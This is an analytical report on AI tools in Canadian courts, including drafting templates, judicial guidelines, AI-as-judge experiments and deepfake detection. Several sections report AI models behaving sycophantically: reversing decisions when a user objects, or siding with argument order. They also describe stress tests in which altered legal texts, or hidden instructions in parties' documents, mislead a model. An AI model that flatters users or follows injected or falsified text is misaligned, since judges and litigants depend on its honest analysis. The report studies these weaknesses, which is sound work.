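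Queen's has not published a sample template, so an invented small-claims case is used here to illustrate the possibilities. A contractor sues a customer for the last $4,000 of a $6,000 bathroom renovation. The customer won't pay because several tiles are loose. The contractor says repairs would cost $500, while the customer says $1,400. If the work is substantially complete, the customer owes the balance less the cost of the repairs.

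| Kind of template | What the software supplies | What the judge supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Headings and questions, such as whether the work was substantially complete | All the findings and all the text |
| Outline with the law | The same, plus a paragraph on the legal rule and the subtraction at the end | The findings and the reasons for them |
| Full draft | A complete decision that accepts the customer's estimate and awards the contractor $2,600 | Corrections and approval |

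With the second kind, the judge still has to decide whom to believe about the tiles. Once the judge enters $1,400, ordinary code can calculate the award. In the full draft, the model has already selected one of the two estimates, and a judge with 30 more files waiting may well accept it. A reasoning flow could produce any of the three kinds, depending on which steps its designer assigns to the model.

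### The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines

The Canadian Judicial Council (CJC) oversees the country's federally appointed judges. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) contains its first rules on AI. A judge may not delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, however capable. Judges may consult a clerk on a legal question, have an assistant proofread and format a draft, check their spelling and grammar with software, and dictate to a speech-recognition program.

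A clerk who answers a legal question may write several pages of analysis, and the judge may use some of it. Given the comparison with clerks, the 2024 edition doesn't forbid judges to use text written by another person or an AI tool, as long as they make the decisions themselves.

The 2024 edition also covers courts that buy or build AI tools. Before introducing AI, administrators must formally assess its effects on judicial independence, workload, privacy and access to justice, among other things. Felsky and Eltis recommend starting with a pilot or a closed test environment. The tool must also provide explanations of its output that users and the people affected can understand. The visible steps of a reasoning flow should make this easier. Felsky and Eltis warn that relying too much on proprietary AI, even if publicly funded, could compromise judicial independence. The project addresses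 this concern well because a court could keep and modify its own copy of the open-source code.

The Canadian Judicial Council released a second edition of its AI guidelines on October 20, 2026, along with separate guidance on digital evidence. The first edition aimed to raise awareness of AI's risks while encouraging safe uses. According to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, the second aims to encourage judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, within the limits of judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

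Macintosh Zheng, who counts fictitious citations in Canadian decisions, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks are suitable for AI. He welcomed the new emphasis because AI could make courts more efficient, and asked why only Bay Street, where Toronto's big law firms are concentrated, should benefit.

Under the second edition, a judge who uses AI does not usually have to tell the parties. The council compares AI tools to law clerks, legal researchers, translation software and spell-checkers, which judges also use without announcing it. Courts as institutions, however, must disclose which tools they use and how, and be ready to explain what the tools do, who oversees them, and how the court evaluated, approved and secured them.

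The comparison works well for a spell-checker but less well for a tool that drafts reasons. A mistake in a court's template could affect every case of that type, not just the cases a particular clerk worked on. OpenJustice would make it easy for the court to publish the template, and if it did, lawyers could look for such mistakes. A losing party would still not know whether the judge had used the template in their case.

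The lawyer Kyla Lee objected to the same gap in Quebec's guidelines. Lee (2026) writes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the only reliable sign of AI use is a citation that does not check out, so the parties' lawyers have to find it. People without lawyers are even less likely to find it. A good template might leave no such sign, because its citations would be real.

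The council also has no authority over provincially appointed judges, who sit in many of the high-volume courts that Queen's has in mind, including the provincial courts that hear most criminal cases. These courts can adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Nova Scotia's courts, including its provincial and small-claims courts, had endorsed the 2024 edition when Mach surveyed Canada's courts earlier in 2026.

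### Quebec's stricter rules

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used AI. On September 4, the Quebec Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the province's municipal courts released joint guidelines for their judges. The guidelines also cover judges outside the council's authority, so a high-volume court in Quebec would have to follow them.

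Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). They may not use it for substantive legal reasoning or to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, or decide the outcome. They also may not have it draft those parts of a decision.

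The test covers the effect of using AI as well as the judge's purpose. Even a judge who only wants to save time must not use a tool if the effect is "formulating the reasons for a decision". That rules out the full draft in the renovation case. It probably also rules out having a model write a paragraph on the law for the case, since the legal rule is part of the reasons. A standard paragraph that judges wrote themselves would be easier to defend, and a blank outline should cause no difficulty.

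Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how better design can make law more accessible, agrees with the guidelines' limits but dislikes their form. He told Melnitzer (2026), in *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*, that the guidelines are a list of prohibitions and risks. He argues that this leaves judges to abstain whenever they are unsure, or to conclude that they cannot use AI at all and still comply.

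The list of permitted uses shows that he exaggerates somewhat, but the confidentiality rules prohibit much of what it allows. Judges should not give AI tools their draft judgments, their notes on ongoing cases or legally protected information. They must also keep out documents from the parties unless someone has verified the contents, because a document can contain hidden instructions that skew the AI's output. The guidelines do not define verification. A judge may therefore use AI to polish their own writing, but not a draft judgment, which is probably what most judges would want to polish.

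The courts had practical reasons for being so strict, since none of them had an authorized, secure AI tool and the workings of commercial tools are largely opaque. *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026) lists the lack of a secure tool among the problems the courts wanted to address.

OpenJustice could help with that if a Quebec court ran it on its own machines with an open-weight model. The court could also inspect the code and the flow, although the model would still be hard to interpret. The ban on drafting reasons would probably remain even with better security, because the Quebec courts base it on their view that generative AI has neither judgment nor conscience and is not accountable to anyone.

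### What Canadian courts are using now

Mach surveyed 51 courts in April 2026, and 21 responded. Eleven said that the council's 2024 principles shape how their judges approach generative AI, and only three had rules for law clerks. Some of the 30 courts that did not respond may have unpublished policies, so these figures are minimums.

According to the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas, Canadian courts mainly use AI for translation, transcription pilots and research support. Mach's survey gives specific examples:

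| Court | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Superior Court of Quebec | Nine Microsoft Copilot assistants for judges | Trial with 22 judges, December 2025 to March 2026 |
| Quebec Court of Appeal | Several AI products for legal work | The court barred them after several judges tried them |
| Nova Scotia Court of Appeal | Summaries of its own decisions, made with a tool from the firm Lexum | Permanent, after a pilot that ended in March 2025 |
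| Supreme Court of British Columbia | Rough automatic transcripts of trials | Pilot |
| Supreme Court of the Northwest Territories | Speech-to-text transcription | In use |
| Federal Court | Translation aids for its language specialists | In use |

The trial at Quebec's Superior Court came closest to what Queen's is planning, although the judges were not allowed to use the tools to draft rulings. The assistants drew on sources such as the Civil Code, the Criminal Code and the court's internal guide to family law, and could not browse the web or use the model's general knowledge. Of the judges who answered the court's questionnaire, 89 per cent said they often used the tools to revise text, 63 per cent to translate, 63 per cent to help with drafting and 53 per cent to do legal research.

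The court documented fewer than 10 hallucinations in 893 sessions, or about 1 per cent at most. This is encouraging, but many of the sessions must have involved rewording or translating, where a model is unlikely to invent a case. The rate for legal research alone could be much higher, and the court found the tools unreliable for specialized research. It also found that 84 per cent of respondents considered the tools useful and no threat to their professional autonomy. The published percentages are consistent with 19 respondents, so that would be 16 judges, all volunteers.

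The court's selection criteria would make a good checklist for an OpenJustice pilot. The court wanted the data to stay in Canada, no training on what judges typed, a closed environment without web access, and word-for-word quotation of legal sources where relevant. An open-weight model running on a court's own machines could meet most of these criteria. It would also solve a problem the court reported with Microsoft's tools, which can behave differently after Microsoft updates them.

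Staffing would be harder, because the Superior Court has no AI specialist and depends on the province's justice ministry for hiring. The Quebec Court of Appeal told Mach that its resources for evaluating and deploying such tools were "more than limited". In British Columbia, the Court of Appeal complained that AI legal software is often too expensive even for institutions. Free code would help with the price, but courts would still need staff to evaluate and deploy the tools.

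The Federal Court did not take part in the survey. In September 2025 it promised to hold public consultations before making any ruling with AI or an automated decision system, and Mach still gave this as its position when she updated the survey a year later. The drafting tool is meant for courts like this one, which hears large numbers of similar immigration cases. If the court adopted a template that proposed reasons, it could argue that the judge who edits and signs the text still makes the ruling. Many people whose cases went through the template would probably disagree, and the court would be wise to consult them before adopting it.

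### What a summary leaves out

Quebec's guidelines also allow a strictly descriptive summary of testimony. The AI may restate who said what, and in what order, all of which the judge can check against the record. Only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Shniger considers the distinction unworkable and thinks it wastes AI's main strength, pointing out inconsistencies.

He is right that describing and judging are hard to separate. A program that reduces 200 pages of testimony to two leaves out 99 per cent of it, and that selection is in effect a judgment about what matters. Suppose the renovation customer mentions once, in a long answer about money, that they refused the contractor's offer to fix the tiles for free. That refusal could reduce what the customer may deduct for repairs. If the summary omits it, the judge could check every sentence of the summary against the transcript,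 find them all accurate, and still miss the refusal.

The risk with testimony is smaller than it looks, because the judge was in the room and may remember the answer. The tool is more dangerous with a 100-page filing that the judge has not read. Judges who complain about long AI-written filings will be tempted to use it on them.

Summaries of finished decisions are safer. During Nova Scotia's pilot, the Court of Appeal published a summary only after the judge who chaired the panel approved it. That judge knows the case and can notice what is missing. The French working group rejected publishing automatic summaries, but its court would have to check far more of them. British Columbia's Court of Appeal lets its clerks use the AI summaries on CanLII, a public database of Canadian law, to navigate a case, but not cite them.

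A week after the council's second edition appeared, Salyzyn (2026) credited the council for its thoughtful work on AI and devoted the column *Summarize This?* to summaries.

### Where the project's functions would fall

Queen's announced the drafting tool three months before the council published its three categories, and neither has said publicly which categories the tool's planned functions fall into. This report infers the placings below from the bar on delegation, the kinds of help that the 2024 edition allows and the reported contents of Quebec's guidelines.

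| Function | Likely category under the council's guidelines | Likely position in Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Appropriate | A blank template is fine, but a draft judgment should not go into an AI tool |
| Summarizing | Appropriate for testimony the judge has heard, high-risk for filings the judge has not read | Allowed for testimony if strictly descriptive and not confidential |
| Proposing reasons | High-risk if the judge has already made the findings, inappropriate if the software makes them | Barred |
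| Flagging inconsistency | Appropriate for research on published rulings, high-risk while the judge is deciding a case | Finding earlier rulings is allowed, but having AI assess their relevance is probably barred |

Flagging inconsistency is the hardest use to classify, partly because the term covers two different tasks. The project aims to compare rulings with one another, but software could also look for contradictions within the evidence, such as a witness giving two dates for the same meeting. A judge can check that kind of contradiction quickly. But if the program reports five contradictions in one side's testimony and none in the other's, it influences the judge's view of who is credible, even though it may have missed some in the other side's testimony.

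Several of these classifications depend on when the judge sees the output. A designer could build that timing into a reasoning flow. In the renovation case, the program could be set to write nothing about the tiles until the judge had entered a repair cost and a reason for choosing it. This would take the judge longer than approving a finished draft, so the tool would save less time.

### When a template would amount to delegation

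A judge who approves a full draft without considering the evidence would most clearly breach the council's rule. A judge who makes the findings and has software turn them into paragraphs probably complies with it. The rule is harder to apply when a judge reads a proposed finding, looks at the photographs of the tiles and agrees. The judge may have thought hard about the finding or may just have seen no reason to object, and the judgment would look the same either way.

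Canadian law already has a test for judgments that contain someone else's words. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge was impartial and did the job properly, unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

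Lee thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail this test. That seems too strong if the judge made the findings and AI only helped with the wording. Even a judgment that AI drafted in full and the judge approved might be hard to challenge, because the presumption favours the judge and the losing party would have little evidence. Appeals will probably catch only obvious cases, such as a judgment with invented citations, so in other cases the rule against delegation depends on judges choosing to follow it.

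OpenJustice could supply the missing evidence if it kept a record of each step, which might show, for example, that a judge approved a ten-page draft in 40 seconds. But Canadian law generally protects judges' deliberations from disclosure, so before any pilot, a court would have to decide who could see the record. Queen's Law does not address whether the parties could see the audits it promises.

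Neither the university's announcement nor the Law Times article mentions the bar on delegation. Dahan comes closest to addressing it when he argues that judges and lawyers "can encode their reasoning directly into the system" and then inspect how it reaches a result. This argument works well for a judge using a flow they wrote, since many judges presumably already reuse their own checklists and standard paragraphs. It works less well when a whole court uses a flow that a few colleagues wrote, because the other judges would be relying on reasoning that is not their own. The council's 2024 guidelines protect the independence of individual judges as well as that of the court.

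The court could make the flow optional and let judges depart from it without having to explain why. Fewer of its decisions would then follow the same pattern, undercutting the consistency the tool is supposed to deliver.

A draft written by software may influence even a careful judge. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber* describes a gradual shift from writing judgments to editing them. The column cites research in which essays by different language models converged on a smaller set of arguments than people use. In another set of studies, human essays collectively contained two to eight times as much creative content as AI-written ones. The column warns that the common law, which develops as judges reason in different ways, will narrow if they all start from similar drafts.

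These studies looked at essays, and the second set used GPT-4, which is now old. Judgments also need less variety than essays. The column accepts that some conformity is good, and mentions a doctoral thesis by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan in favour of more standardization in written reasons. The column objects to letting a model's usual patterns set the standard. If judges write the flow, people choose the structure, which answers about half of the objection. Many of the words would still come from the model, as would many of the arguments in a full draft.

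Those choices can favour one side. The column describes a study that had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos on whether to prosecute. The model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the researchers asked it to take the defence's perspective. A template with neutral headings would not necessarily prevent this.

Steph Swierenga, a reader who commented on the column, suggested how a court could check whether its judgments were becoming more alike. It could track how many different authorities judges cite and how closely the wording of comparable decisions matches, then compare both with the years before AI drafting. A pilot of the Queen's tool would also need a comparison group of judges working without it, because many judges may start using other AI tools during the same years.

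## Experiments that put AI models in the judge's seat

When a drafting tool proposes reasons, a language model does part of the judging. Researchers have tested how models handle this work by giving them whole cases to decide. Two of the cases come from earlier experiments on US federal judges, so researchers can compare the models' decisions with the judges'.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges realistic court papers for a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge had 50 minutes. The legal problem was choice of law, meaning which state's law governs a dispute with links to more than one state.

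American courts do this in two main ways. An older rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A newer standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the judge has to weigh. Klerman and Spamann varied three things at random:

- the court, in Wyoming or South Dakota, and with it the choice-of-law test
- the state where the accident happened and the state where both parties lived, using Kansas and Nebraska
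- which party was more sympathetic

The choice of state can change the award. Suppose the crash happened in a state that caps damages, but both drivers live in a state that does not. The rule leads to the capped amount, while the standard will often lead to full compensation because both drivers live in the other state. If judges follow the law, moving the crash across the border should change what they award.

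Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the decisions, and no sign that sympathy did. In their 2021 draft, they reported that many judges gave full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Judges supposed to apply the newer standard tended to follow the old rule instead, according to the researchers' summary in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. The researchers also detected some bias towards plaintiffs under both tests. The experiment had eight versions of the case and only seven or eight judges for each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

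In early 2026, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran published *Silicon Formalism*, in which they gave the same problem to GPT-5. The model applied the law correctly every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave that April. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because a draft of the original study had been public since 2021 and could have been in its training data.

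GPT-4o, an older model, had behaved in a similar way. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) had federal judges spend 55 minutes on a war-crimes appeal, varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, and found that sympathy influenced the judges. Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and they could not prompt it to decide as the judges had.

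### Faithful to the law or lacking judgment

According to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war-crimes result could mean either that the judges were fallible or that they were wiser than the model.

The first reading would appeal to litigants. An injured driver's compensation should not depend on which judge hears the case, and GPT-5 would have given the same answer to every driver in the same position.

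Posner has doubts about that kind of consistency. Studies have found that law students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. Experience may teach a judge to recognize when a rule will produce an unjust result.

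The accident experiment gives this second reading little support. If the judges had been bending the law to be fair, the more sympathetic party should have done better, but it did not. Factual errors are not discretion, and the judges who fell back on the old rule used less discretion than the law gave them. The awards of full compensation fit better, since many judges may have thought the cap unfair, but a trial judge is not normally free to disregard a valid cap for that reason.

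### When the law asks for discretion

Sentencing is a better test of discretion, because the law usually expects judges to consider the circumstances. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and written evidence. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: one that followed the court's actual decision, a rigid one that applied the statute and ignored the circumstances, and an ungrounded one that argued from the story without proper legal support.

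The model has to choose the charge, the type of outcome and the sentence. Software then finds which of the three reference judgments has the closest outcome, based on both the type of outcome and the length of the sentence. Suppose a court sent a thief to prison for three months, while the rigid reference judgment was twelve months. If the model chooses ten months in prison, its judgment counts as rigid.

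The last column below shows which way a model's misses lean. It is the number of rigid misses minus the number of ungrounded ones, divided by all misses. A score of +1 means that every miss was rigid, and −1 that every miss was ungrounded. The counts are converted from the published percentages of 128 test cases:

| System | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded | Direction of misses |
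|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with JusticeAgent | 109 | 12 | 7 | +0.26 |

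Tu and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend towards unsupported grounds and frontier models towards the statute's default. That describes the direction of their misses, but no commercial model produced more rigid judgments than any open-weight model. The commercial models made far fewer ungrounded judgments, so their few remaining misses were mostly rigid. GPT-5.6's score of +0.75 is based on only eight cases.

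GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 94 per cent of cases, so a model that follows rules closely can apparently weigh circumstances too. This is less certain because the recordings were public, and a large model might have recognized a case even with the names changed. The comparison also ignores the reasoning, so a model could match the court's sentence for bad reasons.

The last row, Tu and colleagues' JusticeAgent, is the most relevant to Queen's because it resembles a reasoning flow. It assigns each element of the offence to a separate AI agent, which has to tie its finding to evidence. A judging agent then applies the law, using stored lessons about how courts have treated similar circumstances. With this system, a 27-billion-parameter model matched Claude Sonnet 5 working alone.

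When the researchers removed the map of elements, ungrounded judgments rose from 7 to 17 and rigid ones fell by one. Written steps may therefore help keep a model tied to the facts. The lessons about circumstances were supposed to prevent rigidity, but removing them added two ungrounded judgments and two rigid ones, so the test does not show that they did.

### The better advocate's advantage

A judge should be open to a good argument without simply siding with the more skilful lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well models do this on 15 appeals that had divided real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of different ability wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty set-ups, some using the same models and others using different ones, then acted as judges,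 each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should win half the time if the judge ignores the arguments. The researchers' persuadability score is the distance between an advocate's win rate and 50 per cent. If one advocate wins 75 per cent of the time, the score is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Between the strongest and weakest advocates, the stronger won from 63 to over 90 per cent. The researchers also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and in a separate test gave the judge only an argument against its earlier decision:

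| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Result changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner (open-weight) | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 70% | 26% | 93% |
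| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 62% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

The first column is hard to interpret without a figure for human judges who read the same arguments. Some of the advantage was probably deserved. When Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself, the version that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. That suggests the arguments' legal content mattered at least a little.

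A low win rate for the stronger advocate can also result from a judge's failure to tell strong arguments from weak ones, rather than from its independence. This is probably true of GPT-5 nano, which had the lowest such rate in the table but changed its decision in more than half of the cases when the order was reversed.

The second column is the more worrying one for a court, because the order of the arguments should never decide a case. Small open-weight models, the kind the lab favours, changed their decisions in 28 to 38 per cent of trials when the order changed. The larger DeepSeek-chat did so in 16 per cent, about as often as GPT-5.1. A court could catch many of these changes cheaply by running each analysis again with the order reversed and sending any disagreement to the judge.

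Sycophancy is harder to deal with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 per cent of trials when it was given only the opposing argument, but in 55 per cent when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision. A judge who objects to a tool's draft creates much the same situation. The tool may change its draft whether or not the objection is sound, and the judge may take the change as confirmation that the objection was right.

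Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that simulated US Supreme Court justices to help lawyers rehearse. The models asked realistic questions and covered more than 60 per cent of the legal issues the real justices raised. But they were extremely sycophantic and did very poorly in adversarial tests, including some where the lawyers broke courtroom decorum.

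### When the law in front of the model is false

A tool for judges would read statutes from a database and documents from the parties, and some of these will be wrong. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (*Sycophants in the Courtroom*, 2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as when one repeals another. They tested each AI model without any texts, with the genuine texts, and with texts they had altered.

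The alterations changed such things as dates, exceptions and the relation between two laws. They pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to discount misleading material. With four options, guessing would give about 25 per cent:

| Model | No texts | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
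| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer 70 per cent of the questions from memory, but the altered texts led it away from most of those answers. When the researchers altered only a fifth of the passages, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 88.4 per cent with genuine texts to 35.7 per cent.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at resisting false authority, but their "citation sycophancy index" exaggerates the effect. By their formula, the index is a model's error rate with genuine texts divided by its error rate with altered ones, and a higher score is supposed to mean more resistance. Llama scores 46.9 per cent and GPT-OSS 120B only 8.7, largely because Llama makes so many mistakes with the genuine texts. Reading an altered law accurately also lowers a model's score, because the model will choose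 the wrong answer more often than one that reads it badly.

They also say the problem is worse in law than in medicine, where they ran a parallel test. That holds for the two GPT-OSS models and, by a few points, for Gemini, but the other four models did worse on the altered medical texts than on the legal ones. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A court should not count on the model to notice a forged statute that looks official, which would probably fool a human law clerk too. In a reasoning flow, ordinary code could check that a statute came from the official database and was in force on the relevant date. If the court also checked the parties' citations before the model read their arguments, fewer invented cases would get into the draft.

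### Judges who start from an AI draft

The main question for the project is what happens when a judge and a model work together, and this is where there is the least evidence. No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges drafts written by a language model and compared their decisions with those of judges who had none. It is therefore unknown whether such drafts change outcomes, save time or introduce errors in real courts.

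The nearest evidence comes from other situations. In the experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students worked faster and better with AI, but they were doing lawyers' tasks. Quebec's Superior Court asked judges whether its AI assistants were useful but did not compare the judges' decisions.

Surveys cited by the University of Chicago Law School suggest that a majority of US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity, without waiting for better evidence. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try frontier models. This environment could also host experiments.

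The bathroom renovation case would make a simple experiment. All the judges would see the same evidence about the loose tiles. One group would get a draft that accepts the customer's repair estimate and awards the contractor $2,600, and a second would get a draft that accepts the contractor's estimate and awards $3,500. The average awards would differ by $900 if every judge approved the draft, and would be about the same if the drafts had no influence. A third group without a draft would show how much time the tool saves, and citing an invented case in some of the drafts would show how often judges catch a false citation.

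### Whose reasoning should a flow encode?

Dahan wants judges and lawyers to write down how they reason. In the accident experiment, however, 61 experienced judges did not reason the same way about a routine case. Whoever writes the flow therefore has to decide whether it should follow judges' practice or the law.

The argument for following practice is strongest where the law leaves judges discretion. A statute may allow anything from a fine to five years in prison, and only past sentences show what courts treat as normal. A tool that reflects practice would also give litigants a more realistic forecast. Even departures from a clear rule can be informative, because the legislature may want to know why judges repeatedly avoid a damages cap, for example.

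But practice also includes mistakes and bias. A model trained on the 61 decisions would learn the judges' slight preference for plaintiffs along with their experience, and no visible step would reveal it. Such a bias is harder to hide in a written flow, because few judges would openly advise colleagues to ignore the cap. For the same reason, experts who write flows will probably give the official version of their reasoning and leave out some of the practical knowledge the lab hopes to capture.

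Following the law as written respects the legislature's choice and treats similar litigants alike. An appeal court can also check the result. However, GPT-5 applied the choice-of-law tests perfectly without a flow, so expert steps may add little when the answer is clear. They should help more in hard cases, but experts disagree about what the steps should be in those cases.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts and the legal question from 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. The models sided with the majority 91 per cent of the time, probably in part because they remembered the decisions. When the researchers added a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, such as a preference for a law's text over its purpose, the models predicted that justice's answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.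 They were right 83 per cent of the time when the justice was in the majority, but only 41 per cent when the justice had dissented. This tendency to side with the majority suits a trial court, which has to follow the majority, but is less suitable for a supreme court deciding whether to change the law.

The choice of model matters too. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised people on whether to break a contract for a better deal when the other side could be fully compensated. For users who were not lawyers, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Giving advice is different from judging, but a flow that includes an open question could produce different results on different models. A court that replaces the model a flow runs on should first rerun old cases to see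 which results change.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that AI judges are undesirable in principle, however well they perform, because even a system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations between patterns in legal texts. The objection applies fully to a finished AI draft that a judge approves, but much less to a workflow that leaves the findings and the weighing to a person. The Canadian rule against delegation already favours such a workflow.

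Where a step applies a rule, like a damages cap, a court could have the flow follow the text. A judge who thought an exception applied could override the step and record the reason. After a year, the court could read those reasons to see whether the flow lacked a real exception or the judges just disliked the cap. Where a step requires weighing, the flow would list the relevant factors and leave the answer blank.

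Before adopting any flow, the court could also have several of its judges decide the same few files independently. If those judges disagreed as much as the 61 federal judges did, they would have to discuss the law among themselves first.

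## Detecting faked evidence

Researchers who test AI judges give them the facts of each case, but a real court has to establish the facts from evidence, some of which may be fake. In the dispute over the bathroom renovation, the customer could photograph one loose tile and use an image generator to make ten others look cracked.

The Queen's project would look for such fakes by combining visual, audio and metadata signals from the same item, which Queen's Law calls "multimodal analysis". In a video of the bathroom, the pixels might contain statistical patterns typical of an AI generator, or shadows might fall the wrong way. The sound might lack the echo of a tiled room. The metadata might include the name of an editing program, or a date before the contractor laid the tiles.

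Any one of these signals can mislead. The owner of a genuine video may have trimmed it in an editing program, and a phone set to the wrong date will stamp that date on every file. Several signals that point the same way are stronger evidence, as long as they don't share an innocent cause.

### The legal test for a photograph

In Canadian courts, a party who wants to use a disputed photograph must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Authentication is one condition of admissibility, which is whether the court may consider the photograph at all. If the court admits it, the judge or jury then decides its weight, meaning how far to rely on it.

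Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires the party who presents a digital item to authenticate it, and the provinces have similar rules for civil cases. This requirement is not onerous, according to *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026). The act requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding that the item is what it appears to be. The customer's testimony about taking the photograph would probably be enough.

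Courts also have an older test for photographs, which Riverview Legal Group's *Use of Video and Photo Evidence* (2021) quotes from a 1967 Nova Scotia appeal. The photograph must represent the facts accurately, be fair and free of any intention to mislead, and be verified on oath by a person able to do so. A customer willing to fake a photograph may also be willing to lie about it on oath, so this test may be less strict than it sounds.

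The act also presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026). Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specializes in electronic evidence, told Mach that many deepfakes would easily meet this standard. Strictly, the presumption covers the integrity of the storage system, and the party submitting an item must still authenticate it. But Friedman is right that the presumption does little against deepfakes, because a working phone stores a fake as reliably as a real photograph.

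Because the threshold for admitting evidence is so low, courts will have to catch most fakes when they weigh the evidence. A detector's result will seldom be enough to exclude an item, although Queen's Law describes this part of the project as being about admissibility. More often, the result will be one of several reasons to believe or doubt a witness.

Detecting AI use is also different from detecting a lie. The customer could submit an unedited photograph of a neighbour's broken tiles, and a perfect AI detector would pass it. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test set of 600 AI-made images that imitate records, notices and other credible material, treats every synthetic image as untrustworthy. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, since AI-generated images can contain true information and real ones can contain false information. A court can't simplify in this way, because someone who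 uses AI to sharpen a blurry picture of real damage has altered the evidence, perhaps without changing what it proves.

### Claims that real evidence is fake

In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in the Ontario Court of Justice, the accused faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting an officer during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and the camera in the police car had both recorded the encounter. The accused suggested that someone had altered the genuine-looking footage, or that it was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026).

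Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice that technology for making realistic deepfakes is widespread, so nobody had to prove it. But Jones declined to infer that anyone had digitally altered the video to incriminate the accused, Merminod and colleagues report. The judge also warned that as fakes become more convincing, courts must not let the hearing on authenticity become meaningless. The two cameras probably made the claim harder to believe, since a forger would have had to alter both recordings consistently.

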